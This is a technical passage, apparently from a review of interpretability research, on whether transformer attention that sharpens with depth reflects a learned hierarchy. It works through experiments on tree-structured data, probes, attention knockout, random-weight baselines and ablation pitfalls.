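Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, generated sequences of 16 symbols from a binary tree. The root is one of four symbols. A pair of symbols replaces it, chosen according to a fixed table of probabilities, and the same table then applies to each symbol in the pair. Four rounds produce the 16 symbols, called leaves, and the model receives only these. Each pair can come from only one symbol, so anyone who knows the table can work back from the leaves to the root.

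A filtering parameter, *k*, removes the upper levels of the tree. With *k* = 2, for example, the four second-level symbols depend directly on the root rather than on the first-level symbols, and each generates a block of four leaves as usual. Leaves in the same block remain strongly correlated, while different blocks share only the root. In general, each block contains 2⁴⁻ᵏ leaves. The full tree has *k* = 0, and with *k* = 4 each leaf depends only on the root.

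Since the table is known, an exact method can calculate the best possible prediction. The method, belief propagation, passes messages along the tree. An upward message gives the probability of each symbol at one place in the tree, judging from the leaves below it. For a parent with two children, it is

$$\nu_{\text{parent}}(a) \propto \sum_{b,c} M_{abc}\,\nu_{\text{left}}(b)\,\nu_{\text{right}}(c)$$

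where *M*ₐᵦ꜀ is the probability that symbol *a* produces the pair *b*, *c*. To fill in a masked leaf, messages climb from the visible leaves to the root and then come back down to the gap.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to predict either a masked leaf or the root. With enough examples, both kinds reached the accuracy of belief propagation, which is the exact method. Their predicted probabilities also closely matched those from belief propagation, although the training data contained only the correct symbols. When they trained a model on filtered data and tested it on full trees, it scored the same as belief propagation run as if the trees were filtered. The models therefore seem to compute much the same function as belief propagation, including its errors when the assumptions are wrong.

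### Maps that follow the tree

The attention maps come from the models that predict a masked leaf and are averaged over 10,000 sequences. With *k* = 4, attention is nearly uniform. With *k* = 3, it concentrates on neighbouring leaves, and as *k* falls further, blocks appear that are roughly the size of the correlated blocks in the data. For the two least filtered datasets, successive layers also attend to leaves in an order consistent with belief propagation, which combines pairs of leaves first and larger blocks later.

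In one respect this is a better control than an untrained baseline, because all five models have the same architecture and training task and only the structure of the data differs. If the blocks came from the architecture or from training in general, they would also appear with *k* = 4.

Probes support this interpretation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict a leaf's ancestors from its vector after each layer. Accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level that matched the layer and declined for those above. A probe can reliably predict the ancestor three levels up only if attention has added information from the other seven leaves below that ancestor to the leaf's vector. The order was the same when the team trained the probes on just the first and last positions and tested them on all 16, so it is unlikely that the probes had learned the tree themselves.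 In models trained on filtered data, the probes recovered ancestors only up to the level where filtering began.

This is strong evidence of ordered levels. The evidence for composition is less direct, but composition is also likely because the exact method builds each message from the ones below. The researchers prove that four layers are enough, even though sending messages up and down the tree would ordinarily take eight. Their construction replaces the downward pass by storing a separate partial result for each possible parent symbol. It needs vectors of only 28 entries, while the trained models use vectors of 128. The researchers present the construction as an existence proof rather than an exact account of what the trained models do. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites later work showing that, for trees of fixed shape, an upward pass and a single final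 layer are enough, and that trained transformers can find this solution.

The maps were less clear when the model had to predict the root. They still showed blocks of about the right size, but no obvious difference in what each layer did. This model's final step reads all 16 vectors at once, so no single token has to gather everything, and the model can distribute the calculation in many ways. It solved the same tree perfectly, so an unclear map is weak evidence against a hierarchy. Models with three layers also predicted the root about as well as those with four, so a tree with four levels doesn't require one layer per level.

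### One tree, two entropy profiles

In the existence proof, each token attends evenly at each layer to the neighbouring block that shares its next ancestor. Token 1 attends to token 2 in the first layer, tokens 3 and 4 in the second, tokens 5 to 8 in the third and tokens 9 to 16 in the fourth. Attention entropy is the logarithm of the block's size, so it rises with depth as the block doubles at each layer.

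Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that this averaging isn't strictly necessary, although they keep it as a safeguard for masked leaves. If every token in a block already carries the same message about that block, the average equals any one of those messages, so a token could attend to a single representative instead. The feed-forward network then combines the messages of the two neighbouring blocks, and every token in the larger block again carries the same message. The same argument applies at each level, so averaging and attending to a single representative both recover the whole tree.

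| Layer | Token 1 attends evenly to | Entropy (nats) | Token 1 attends to one representative | Entropy (nats) | Average distance over all tokens, either scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3–4 | 0.69 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5–8 | 1.39 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 9–16 | 2.08 | 9 | 0 | 8 |

Attention can't sharpen in either scheme, because each token has only one sibling to attend to in the first layer, so entropy starts at its minimum. Attention distance doubles from layer to layer in both schemes, so for this tree it would be a better sign of the hierarchy than entropy. But distance alone wouldn't be proof, since a model could attend further away in each layer without computing anything about the tree.

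Garnier-Brun and colleagues say that the attention in the proof is compatible with the trained models' maps. If the models do work this way, attention widens with depth in one of the closest known matches between attention and a hierarchy. In a model with nothing to combine, attention is nearly uniform over the 16 tokens, with an entropy of about 2.77 nats. This is higher than in any layer of either scheme, so restoring structure to the data should make attention more selective. A hierarchy can therefore make attention sharper than it would be without structure, even if attention widens from one layer to the next.

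*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) presents a similar choice between two ways to implement the inside–outside algorithm, which extends belief propagation to trees of unknown shape. One construction uses hard attention, in which a head attends to exactly one position, and needs four heads for each hidden grammatical symbol. The other uses soft attention and relative positions, and needs only one head per symbol. Both implement the same algorithm, and the designers chose the softer attention to save heads.

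### Brackets and grammars

Models trained on the same structure also develop different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where "[()]" is valid but "([)]" isn't. Intuitively, the second layer would attend to the most recent bracket still open, since it determines which closing bracket may come next. The models reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but their attention typically didn't follow this pattern and varied widely from model to model.

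Wen and colleagues also proved what the attention must do, assuming that the first layer reports only each bracket's type and nesting depth. A completed pair has no effect on what may come next, so the contributions of its two brackets should cancel. They can do so if the ratio between the attention weights on the opening and the closing bracket is the same whichever closing bracket is attending:

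$$\frac{a_{i,\text{open}}}{a_{i,\text{close}}} = \frac{a_{i',\text{open}}}{a_{i',\text{close}}}$$

Uniform attention satisfies this condition because the ratio is always 1. A second layer can therefore compose with the first, using the nesting depth it computed, even when the second layer's attention entropy is at its maximum. In the team's experiments, models whose attention came closer to meeting the condition tended to generalise better.

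The positions a model attends to can still be informative. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), GPT models trained on artificial grammars develop internal states and attention patterns that resemble dynamic programming, a method that analyses short stretches of text first and reuses the results for longer ones. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes how heads in these models attend to the boundaries of phrases and gather information from their parts. It also proves that transformers can parse grammars of limited depth in this way, layer by layer. The researchers knew where each phrase began and ended, so they could check whether attention fell in the right places. But according to *Physics of Language Models*, it is nearly impossible to work out which version of the method a model has learned.

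### Checking the steps by intervention

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) uses a task that requires composition, in which the model must follow a chain such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b" to find the value of c. If a token can attend only to tokens it already shares information with, each layer can at most triple the number of tokens that token has drawn on. A chain of *D* steps then needs at least log₃(2*D*) layers, which means two layers for three steps and three layers for five steps.

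Muşat trained three 12-layer models, with one head per layer, on chains of three steps. In each model, four heads carried the information and the other eight did nothing useful, so a plot of attention entropy against depth would mostly have shown idle heads. The first working head always joined the two members of each pair, much as an induction circuit starts with a previous-token head, but the rest of the circuit differed between models. Muşat identified the circuits from the attention maps and confirmed them by ablation. The maps helped because the task determined which connections had to exist.

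*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) is the most direct test of composition on designed data, and it doesn't rely on attention maps. Ferry, Ching and Kawai trained three-layer models to restore hidden squares on a board. Fixed arrangements of tokens formed objects, and groups of four objects formed larger composites. The same token could belong to several objects, so a model had to use the surrounding tokens to identify the object.

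The models developed internal codes for the objects, which Ferry and colleagues call level 1 abstractions. When the researchers swapped one object's code for another's, the model filled in the hidden square as if it belonged to the other object. Codes for composites, or level 2 abstractions, appeared clearly only if training sometimes hid a whole object. Otherwise the model could restore each object from its own visible parts without recognising the composite.

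To find out whether level 2 depends on level 1, Ferry and colleagues changed the object codes just before the layer in which the composite codes formed. The correct composite code then failed to form, even though probes could still read the identities of the individual tokens. They also replaced each visible token's vector with the average for its object, which removed the token's identity but kept the object code. The composite code still formed, but it didn't when they used averages for the wrong objects. These results held in four training runs.

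So the lower abstraction was necessary and sufficient for the higher one, as composition requires. Replacing the composite code in the second layer also changed what the model filled in, which shows that the model was using it. The composites were still readable in later stages, but replacing them there had little effect. By then the model was turning abstractions back into individual tokens, much as language models turn abstract features back into words near the output.

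### Sharpening during training

Attention can also sharpen as a model learns something that involves no hierarchy of layers. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s.

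The model learned the rule for one output bit at a time, in sudden jumps. At one jump, the attention entropy of two heads dropped sharply as they switched from attending roughly uniformly to focusing on the relevant input bits. When the researchers added a bias towards the relevant bits, the model learned almost immediately, so finding those bits was the hard part. The sharpening was a sign of real learning, but the model had only one layer, so there was no earlier layer to build on. Deeper models did worse on this task.

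This sharpening happened over training, whereas the claim about hierarchy concerns depth. The experiment still undermines the claim's assumption that attention concentrates because the model has reached a more abstract level. In the same paper, sharpening accompanied composition in Pythia language models learning to repeat a sequence. Some heads changed from nearly uniform attention to the previous-token and copying patterns of an induction circuit. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the new attention patterns into the model's previous checkpoint, the ability to repeat sequences appeared earlier. Sharpening can therefore accompany useful learning with or without composition.

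A two-layer model studied by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, makes the contrast between layers clearer. The model saw four items with their labels, then a new item to label. Three labelling schemes were possible, and the model had to infer the right one from the examples. Accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own attention pattern:

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
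|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | New item attends to itself | New item attends to itself |
| About 75% | New item attends to the four labels | New item attends to itself |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | New item attends to the four labels |

At 75 percent accuracy, attention narrows with depth. If the new item attends evenly to the labels, entropy falls from 1.39 nats in the first layer to 0 in the second, yet the model does not use information about which label belongs to which item. At 100 percent accuracy, the second layer uses the item-label pairs that the first has joined, and entropy rises from 0 to 1.39 nats. These values are idealised, and at 100 percent the attention in the two layers comes from different tokens. Even so, a reader who takes sharpening as a sign of hierarchy, as is usual, would find a hierarchy in the incomplete solution and miss it in the one where the second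 layer builds on the first.

*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of how hierarchies form, based on how attention and the feed-forward block learn together. It predicts that a head first concentrates on the tokens that most often occur alongside the attending token, then gradually attends to less frequent ones as well. Attention entropy should therefore fall and later rise again during training.

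In data from a tree, the most frequent companions are close relatives. Let *L* be the number of levels and *H* the number of levels up to the nearest common ancestor of tokens *l* and *m*. In a limiting case where children nearly always copy their parents and most hidden variables are inactive, the probability that *l* occurs given *m* is

$$P(l \mid m) \approx 1-\frac{H}{L}$$

With four levels, this is 0.75 for siblings and 0.25 for tokens whose common ancestor is three levels up. A lower layer should therefore learn groups of siblings first. Once its feed-forward block represents their parents, the next layer can learn which parents occur together, and so on up the tree. This would be composition. The slow start on distant tokens helps because it leaves those connections to higher layers.

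Tian and colleagues tested part of this on three-layer models trained on artificial trees. They measured how closely each hidden variable in the tree correlated with the feed-forward unit that best matched it. In one of the simpler trees, the average correlation was 0.99 at the lowest level and 0.81 at the next. In a more complex tree, the averages were 0.95 and 0.55. The support is therefore weaker for the more abstract variables. The theory also assumes that the vectors of different words are perpendicular and that the training signal from higher layers stays constant, and it describes models with several layers only qualitatively.

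The fall and rise in entropy appeared in small models the team trained on Wikipedia text, mainly in single-layer models and in the upper layers of deeper ones. It was weaker in OPT and Pythia. A high learning rate left attention extremely sharp, but the models whose entropy had risen again predicted new text best. A layer's sharpness may therefore depend on the learning rate and on when training stopped.

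### What carries over to natural data

Even when data is generated from a known hierarchy, a model's layers don't always match its levels neatly. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a five-layer model on sequences of 32 symbols generated from a tree with five levels. The first two layers encoded the expected levels cleanly. The third also contained part of what was expected in the fourth, and both layers matched their levels less clearly.

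They then looked for a measurement that works without knowing the tree. In their tree, an abstract variable governs a long stretch of symbols, so a layer that encodes it should have similar vectors throughout that stretch. For layer *l*, they measure this similarity between positions *τ* tokens apart as

$$c_l(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_T\big]$$

where *φ* is a token's vector, standardised to have an average of zero and an average squared length of 1. In the fourth layer of the tree-trained model, this similarity dropped in steps where the stretches governed by each variable ended, and the variables that the tree predicts accounted for 55 to 95 percent of it.

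In five language models from the Gemma, Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, similarity over distance also grew with depth. So did the typical number of consecutive tokens for which a feature stayed active, although it levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Most of this growth disappeared when Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' positions, so more frequent activation alone doesn't explain why deep features last longer. When they removed each text's average vector, similarity stopped growing in roughly the second half of the models. This fits the other evidence that abstraction doesn't keep rising towards the output.

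However, a feature that stays active for many words may not be very abstract. For example, it may only mark text inside quotation marks. Similarly, Bogdan's experiment with filler text showed that deep layers can carry simple information about much earlier text. In the artificial tree, more abstract variables apply to longer stretches by design, but in real text the researchers have to assume this.

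Natural language also lacks the regular structure that made the maps of Garnier-Brun and colleagues so clear. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) points out that natural hierarchies branch irregularly and that a model may have to resolve ambiguity about how the parts fit together. In "old cats and dogs", for example, "old" may describe both animals or only the cats. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) introduces some of this irregularity by using grammars in which a symbol can split into either two or three symbols.

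In the fixed tree, tokens 1 to 4 always form a block, so a head can find the block from position alone, and its edges stay sharp in a map averaged over 10,000 sequences. Phrases in real sentences start and end in different places, so a map averaged over many sentences would blur them even if the model parsed every sentence perfectly.

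## Which checks separate a real hierarchy from an artefact?

Even without a known tree for comparison, researchers can test the claim on real data one link at a time: attention sharpens with depth (link 1), the sharpening concerns content (link 2), the model uses what it attends to (link 3), later layers carry more abstract properties (link 4), and later layers compute these properties from earlier layers' output (link 5). The table lists the checks roughly from least to most work.

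| Check | Link | How to run it | What to expect from a hierarchy | What to expect from an artefact | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the direction | 1 | Before measuring, write down which measure should change, which way, by how much and why | The stated change | Any other course | Whether something else causes the same change |
| Separate sink and content | 1, 2 | Compute the sink share and content entropy of each head | Lower content entropy in later layers | A larger sink share and level content entropy | Whether heads select by meaning or by position |
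| Weight by value size | 3 | Multiply each weight by the length of the transformed value vector and rescale | Peaks on the same tokens | Peaks that shrink or move | Whether later layers use the contribution |
| Compare baselines | 2 | Repeat the measurement with random weights, other training runs and shuffled text | Sharpening in every trained run, weaker on shuffled text | The same curve with random weights or shuffled text | What training has taught the model |
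| Cut attention links | 3 | Block the sharp links in several layers, then block control links in the same layers | Much more damage than from the controls | Little damage, or as much from the controls | What information the links carried |
| Probe for named levels | 4 | Train probes for simple and abstract properties on every layer, with control tasks | Abstract properties become readable later | The same order with random weights, or none once distance is equal | Whether the model uses the properties |
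| Remove the simpler property | 5 | Erase it before the abstract one forms, then erase random directions instead | The abstract property fails to form | It forms anyway, or random erasure does equal harm | Whether other abstractions form in the same way |
| Retrain with a change | 2 | Alter the position encoding, gating or training recipe | Sharpening that survives at equal performance | Sharpening that vanishes at equal performance | Whether the surviving sharpening is abstract |

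If a check on links 1 to 3 fails, the attention map can't be used as evidence of a hierarchy. The model may still have one, and probes and interventions may still reveal it.

### Checks that need a single run

A study that predicts beforehand whether attention will narrow or widen can't count both results as success. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) is a good example of stating the direction in advance, on a similar question. In the models it studies, probes can outline objects more accurately in later layers, and the paper tests whether attention between image patches causes the improvement. If wrongly labelled patches spread their errors, blocking attention to them should speed up the correction. If correctly labelled patches help correct the others, blocking attention to them should slow it down.

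A prediction also needs a tolerance. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two estimates of the layer by which a model has extracted the necessary information from an image. The researchers decided beforehand to count estimates within two layers of each other as equal. Similarly, a claim about sharpening could require content entropy to fall by at least 1 nat between two named layers.

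A hypothetical audit shows why the sink needs separate treatment. A 12-layer model reads passages of 200 tokens, and the attention entropy of the last token falls from 4.00 nats in layer 2 to 1.02 in layer 10. This looks like a change from about 55 tokens to fewer than 3. If all heads in a layer behave alike, the entropy identity from earlier splits the two values as follows:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 10 |
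|---|---|---|
| Sink share, *s* | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Content entropy | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Entropy of the split between sink and content, *h*(*s*) | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Contribution of content, (1 − *s*) × 4.0 | 3.80 | 0.60 |
| Total entropy | 4.00 | 1.02 |

Outside the sink, the heads spread their attention as widely in layer 10 as in layer 2. The growing sink causes the entire 2.98-nat fall in entropy, so the sharpening is no reason to expect abstraction in layer 10.

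The values for individual heads matter because averages can hide differences between heads. If 85 percent of the heads in layer 10 put all their attention on the sink and the rest ignore it, the mean sink share is still 0.85, but the mean entropy is 0.15 × 4.0, or 0.60 nats. The few heads that ignore the sink are fully active and worth examining separately.

The same run also produces the value vectors, so weighting attention by their size, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, takes little extra computation. Ferrando and colleagues instead score each token by how close its weighted vector is to the head's complete output, which partly accounts for contributions that cancel out.

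### Random weights, other training runs and shuffled text

Testing a visualisation against a randomised model became widely known through work on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image thought to matter for its classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

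Simple gradient maps passed the test because they changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, gave almost the same maps even after randomisation had destroyed everything the network had learned. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. For two other methods, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised, so a comparison by eye would have missed the change. The rank correlation with the original map, counting positive and negative values separately, had dropped to about zero. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to an image transformer and also compares the maps numerically.

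When an untrained model is the baseline for content entropy, the size of its random weights matters. A newly initialised model often has small matching scores and therefore nearly even attention, so almost any trained model will look sharp beside it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also used a stricter baseline, replacing each trained weight matrix with random values that had the same mean and variance. If attention sharpens with depth in such a model too, the scale of the weights may be enough to explain the sharpening.

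Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model described each feature from examples, and the feature was scored on how well the model could then identify where it was active. In the larger Pythia models, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. Random networks can therefore preserve enough of the structure of text to yield interpretable features.

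One measurement did separate the trained transformers from the random ones. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues don't treat this as a direct measure of abstraction, but the trend did not appear with random weights. Sharpening attention must also be absent from random models if it is to count as evidence of a learned hierarchy.

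In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoders instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In the more realistic setting using artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs recovered at most 9 percent of the features, despite reproducing 71 percent of the variance. Even a successful edit therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

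Checking other training runs shows whether a pattern is an accident of one model. Entropy patterns in particular may not carry over, as *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found. The researchers disturbed either the direction or the length of a model's internal vectors, then restored the original attention outputs to see how much of the damage this repaired. In Pythia-410M, it repaired 28.4 percent of the damage from changed directions and 15.2 percent of the damage from changed lengths. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 23.8 and 2.0 percent. The gap between directions and lengths held at both sizes, but the accompanying pattern in attention entropy did not.

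Shuffling the words of a passage separates position from content. A previous-token head stays just as sharp, while a head that attends to the subject of a sentence should no longer have a target. A head that attends to any noun will still have one. It also helps to run the opposite test, which keeps the word order of a real sentence but puts a random word in each place.

Retraining with one change takes the most compute of these comparisons and is usually impractical for large models. It proved useful in the gating experiments, where sinks nearly disappeared while the models predicted text at least as well. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) compares LLaMA-3.2-1B with a version that also uses learned shares to mix the outputs of different layers. The sink on the first token grew with depth in both, but much more in the modified version. Its late attention maps look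 sharper because of how the layers connect. A researcher with only one version of a model can't detect such an effect.

### Cutting attention links

Researchers can test whether a model uses a link between two tokens by blocking it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout. The researchers set the attention score between the tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero, and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

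One experiment used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. In "Beats Music is owned by", for instance, the next word should be "Apple". Blocking the last token's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced that probability by 35 to 45 percent. The last token therefore takes in the relation, "is owned by", before the subject.

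Geva and colleagues also examined what the late attention collects. They converted the subject's vector into its 50 highest-scoring words. In later layers, close to half of these were words associated with the subject in Wikipedia. For the original word vectors, that share averaged only 19 percent in GPT-2 and 29 percent in GPT-J, even for the subject's best token. Early feed-forward blocks had added most of the difference, so in this task late attention collects information that earlier layers computed.

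Blocking a single layer is rarely enough, because information can reach the answer through the layers around it. Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also blocks windows of layers for this reason, and adds a version that blocks a link in every layer.

Blocking any link disturbs the model, so the test also needs controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks different kinds of link in the same four-layer windows, such as attention from an option's marker to that option's description or to the other options. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests which heads connect a cultural item with a matching identity. It cuts the matching identity's links to the item, then does the same for a non-matching identity as a control. It also repeats a knockout 100 times to measure how large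 a change can arise by chance.

Even a well-controlled cut to an attention link also amplifies the links that remain. Removing a link with weight *a* makes the softmax multiply all the remaining weights by 1/(1 − *a*). If "cat" had a weight of 0.9, every other token then counts ten times as much. The damage may come from losing "cat" or from amplifying the rest. Value Zeroing, described earlier, avoids this side effect, so agreement between it and link cutting is stronger evidence than either alone.

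### Probes with control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

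A linear probe for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model older than BERT, reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A small neural network reached 97.3 percent on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order, which matters for link 4. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The first layer's higher accuracy may be because a probe can recognise individual words more easily there. Ranking layers by accuracy alone could therefore place a property at the wrong depth.

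Control tasks are still the usual baseline for probes, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them that way. But control scores depend on the layer as well as the probe. The random labels are tied to word identity, so the control is easier on a layer that preserves identity well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74.48 percent on the control task. That score made the probe look unselective, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is best used alongside a comparison with a model that has random weights.

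The control must also test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to recognise which internal states from a model's written reasoning help it answer correctly without that reasoning. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. Probes for a hierarchy should likewise compare words at equal distances, since Slobodkin and colleagues showed that context length can change the order of levels.

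### Testing for composition

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which readable properties BERT uses by removing them from its vectors one at a time. For each property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no probe could beat guessing. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words, and compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

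Probes could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing this information from the last layer did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property affected word prediction.

The method can remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the study with two methods that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the others. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1 percent before any removal. Each cell shows the accuracy after removing the property,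 then after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used these properties. The method had applied up to 779 projections to vectors with only 768 entries. The gentler methods removed at most 45 directions, and their random controls did almost no damage.

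To test composition, a researcher removes the simpler property before the abstract one forms, then checks whether a probe can still find the abstract one. Ferry and colleagues did the equivalent on their artificial boards by replacing object codes. In a language model, later layers may restore what the researcher removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Erasing them from a later layer lowered scores by 17 to 46 points. A probe could therefore still find the abstract property because later layers had restored the simpler one.

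One remedy is to erase the property at every layer, so that later layers can't restore it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) does this with LEACE. But erasing the property everywhere also makes it harder to tell where the model needed it. To test for composition, it is more informative to erase the simpler property only in the layers before the abstract one appears.

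When researchers compare removals at different depths, they need to measure the result the same number of layers after each removal. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removes concepts from three language models at several depths and measures what is left in the final layer. In 40 of 42 cases, the deepest single removal was the most effective. This may only mean that few layers remained to rebuild the concept, and the study draws no conclusion about causal order.

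Two measurements can show where to look before anyone names a property. One uses only the weights. For two heads whose combined value and output matrices are *W*₁ and *W*₂, Ferrando and colleagues give the score

$$\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is high when the second head reads the directions that the first one writes. For matrices with unrelated orientations, it is about 1/√*d*, or 0.036 in a model with vectors of 768 entries, so only scores well above this suggest a connection.

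The other measurement comes from *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026), which defines coordination between layers by whether a later layer's update changes with what an earlier layer did. If layer *i* adds *F*ᵢ(*h*) to the residual stream *h*, the dependent part of layer *j*'s update is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = F_j\big(h+F_i(h)\big)-F_j(h)$$

In the toy transformer from the first section, δ equals the composition term, *xW*₁*W*₂. In a real model, δ can also differ from zero because layers rescale the vectors they receive, so anything layer *i* adds can shrink the rest of the vector and alter layer *j*'s update. A large δ is therefore a reason to run the removal test on those two layers.

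Researchers can also test whether the hierarchy explains the sharp attention by erasing an abstract property just before the layer where attention is sharp. If attention is sharp there because the model has found that property, it should spread out or move elsewhere. If it stays the same, the hierarchy may be real, but it isn't what made the attention sharp.

### How interventions can mislead

Removing a component may do little damage because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, another increases its effect. GPT-2 has attention heads that compensate in a similar way. Little damage therefore doesn't prove that the component was unused in the intact model.

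*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that this compensation is noisy and traces part of it to rescaling. Removing a head's output can shorten the final vector, and the rescaling step then enlarges what is left. The study shows this with a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could compensate.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many apparent backups are counterweights that already oppose the removed signal in the intact model. Removing the signal changes what they do, so no backup needs to switch on. The researchers tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the signal, and the researchers varied its strength in steps from +1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value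 for the opposite answer). Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. The results cover only one task, so they don't settle what causes self-repair in general.

Their scale also shows why setting a component to zero isn't the same as removing its information. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. The neutral value is 2, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to 0 goes past the neutral value and past the false one, to λ = −2:

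$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta} = \frac{2(2-0)}{1-3} = -2$$

Here *m* is the midpoint, *v* the new value and Δ the difference between the false and true values. The model receives a signal that neither statement would produce, so its subsequent behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Replacing the value with an average over many inputs is often closer to neutral, but Ahmad and colleagues show that this also gives a different dose for each pair of statements.

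Metrics for the faithfulness of a heat map have a related weakness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a metric that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. Importance scores with a higher average keep more words and so do better on this metric. On film reviews, random importance scores kept about 80 words and got a result of 0.132. Four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and got 0.086 to 0.089, while the last layer's attention kept 17 and got 0.052.

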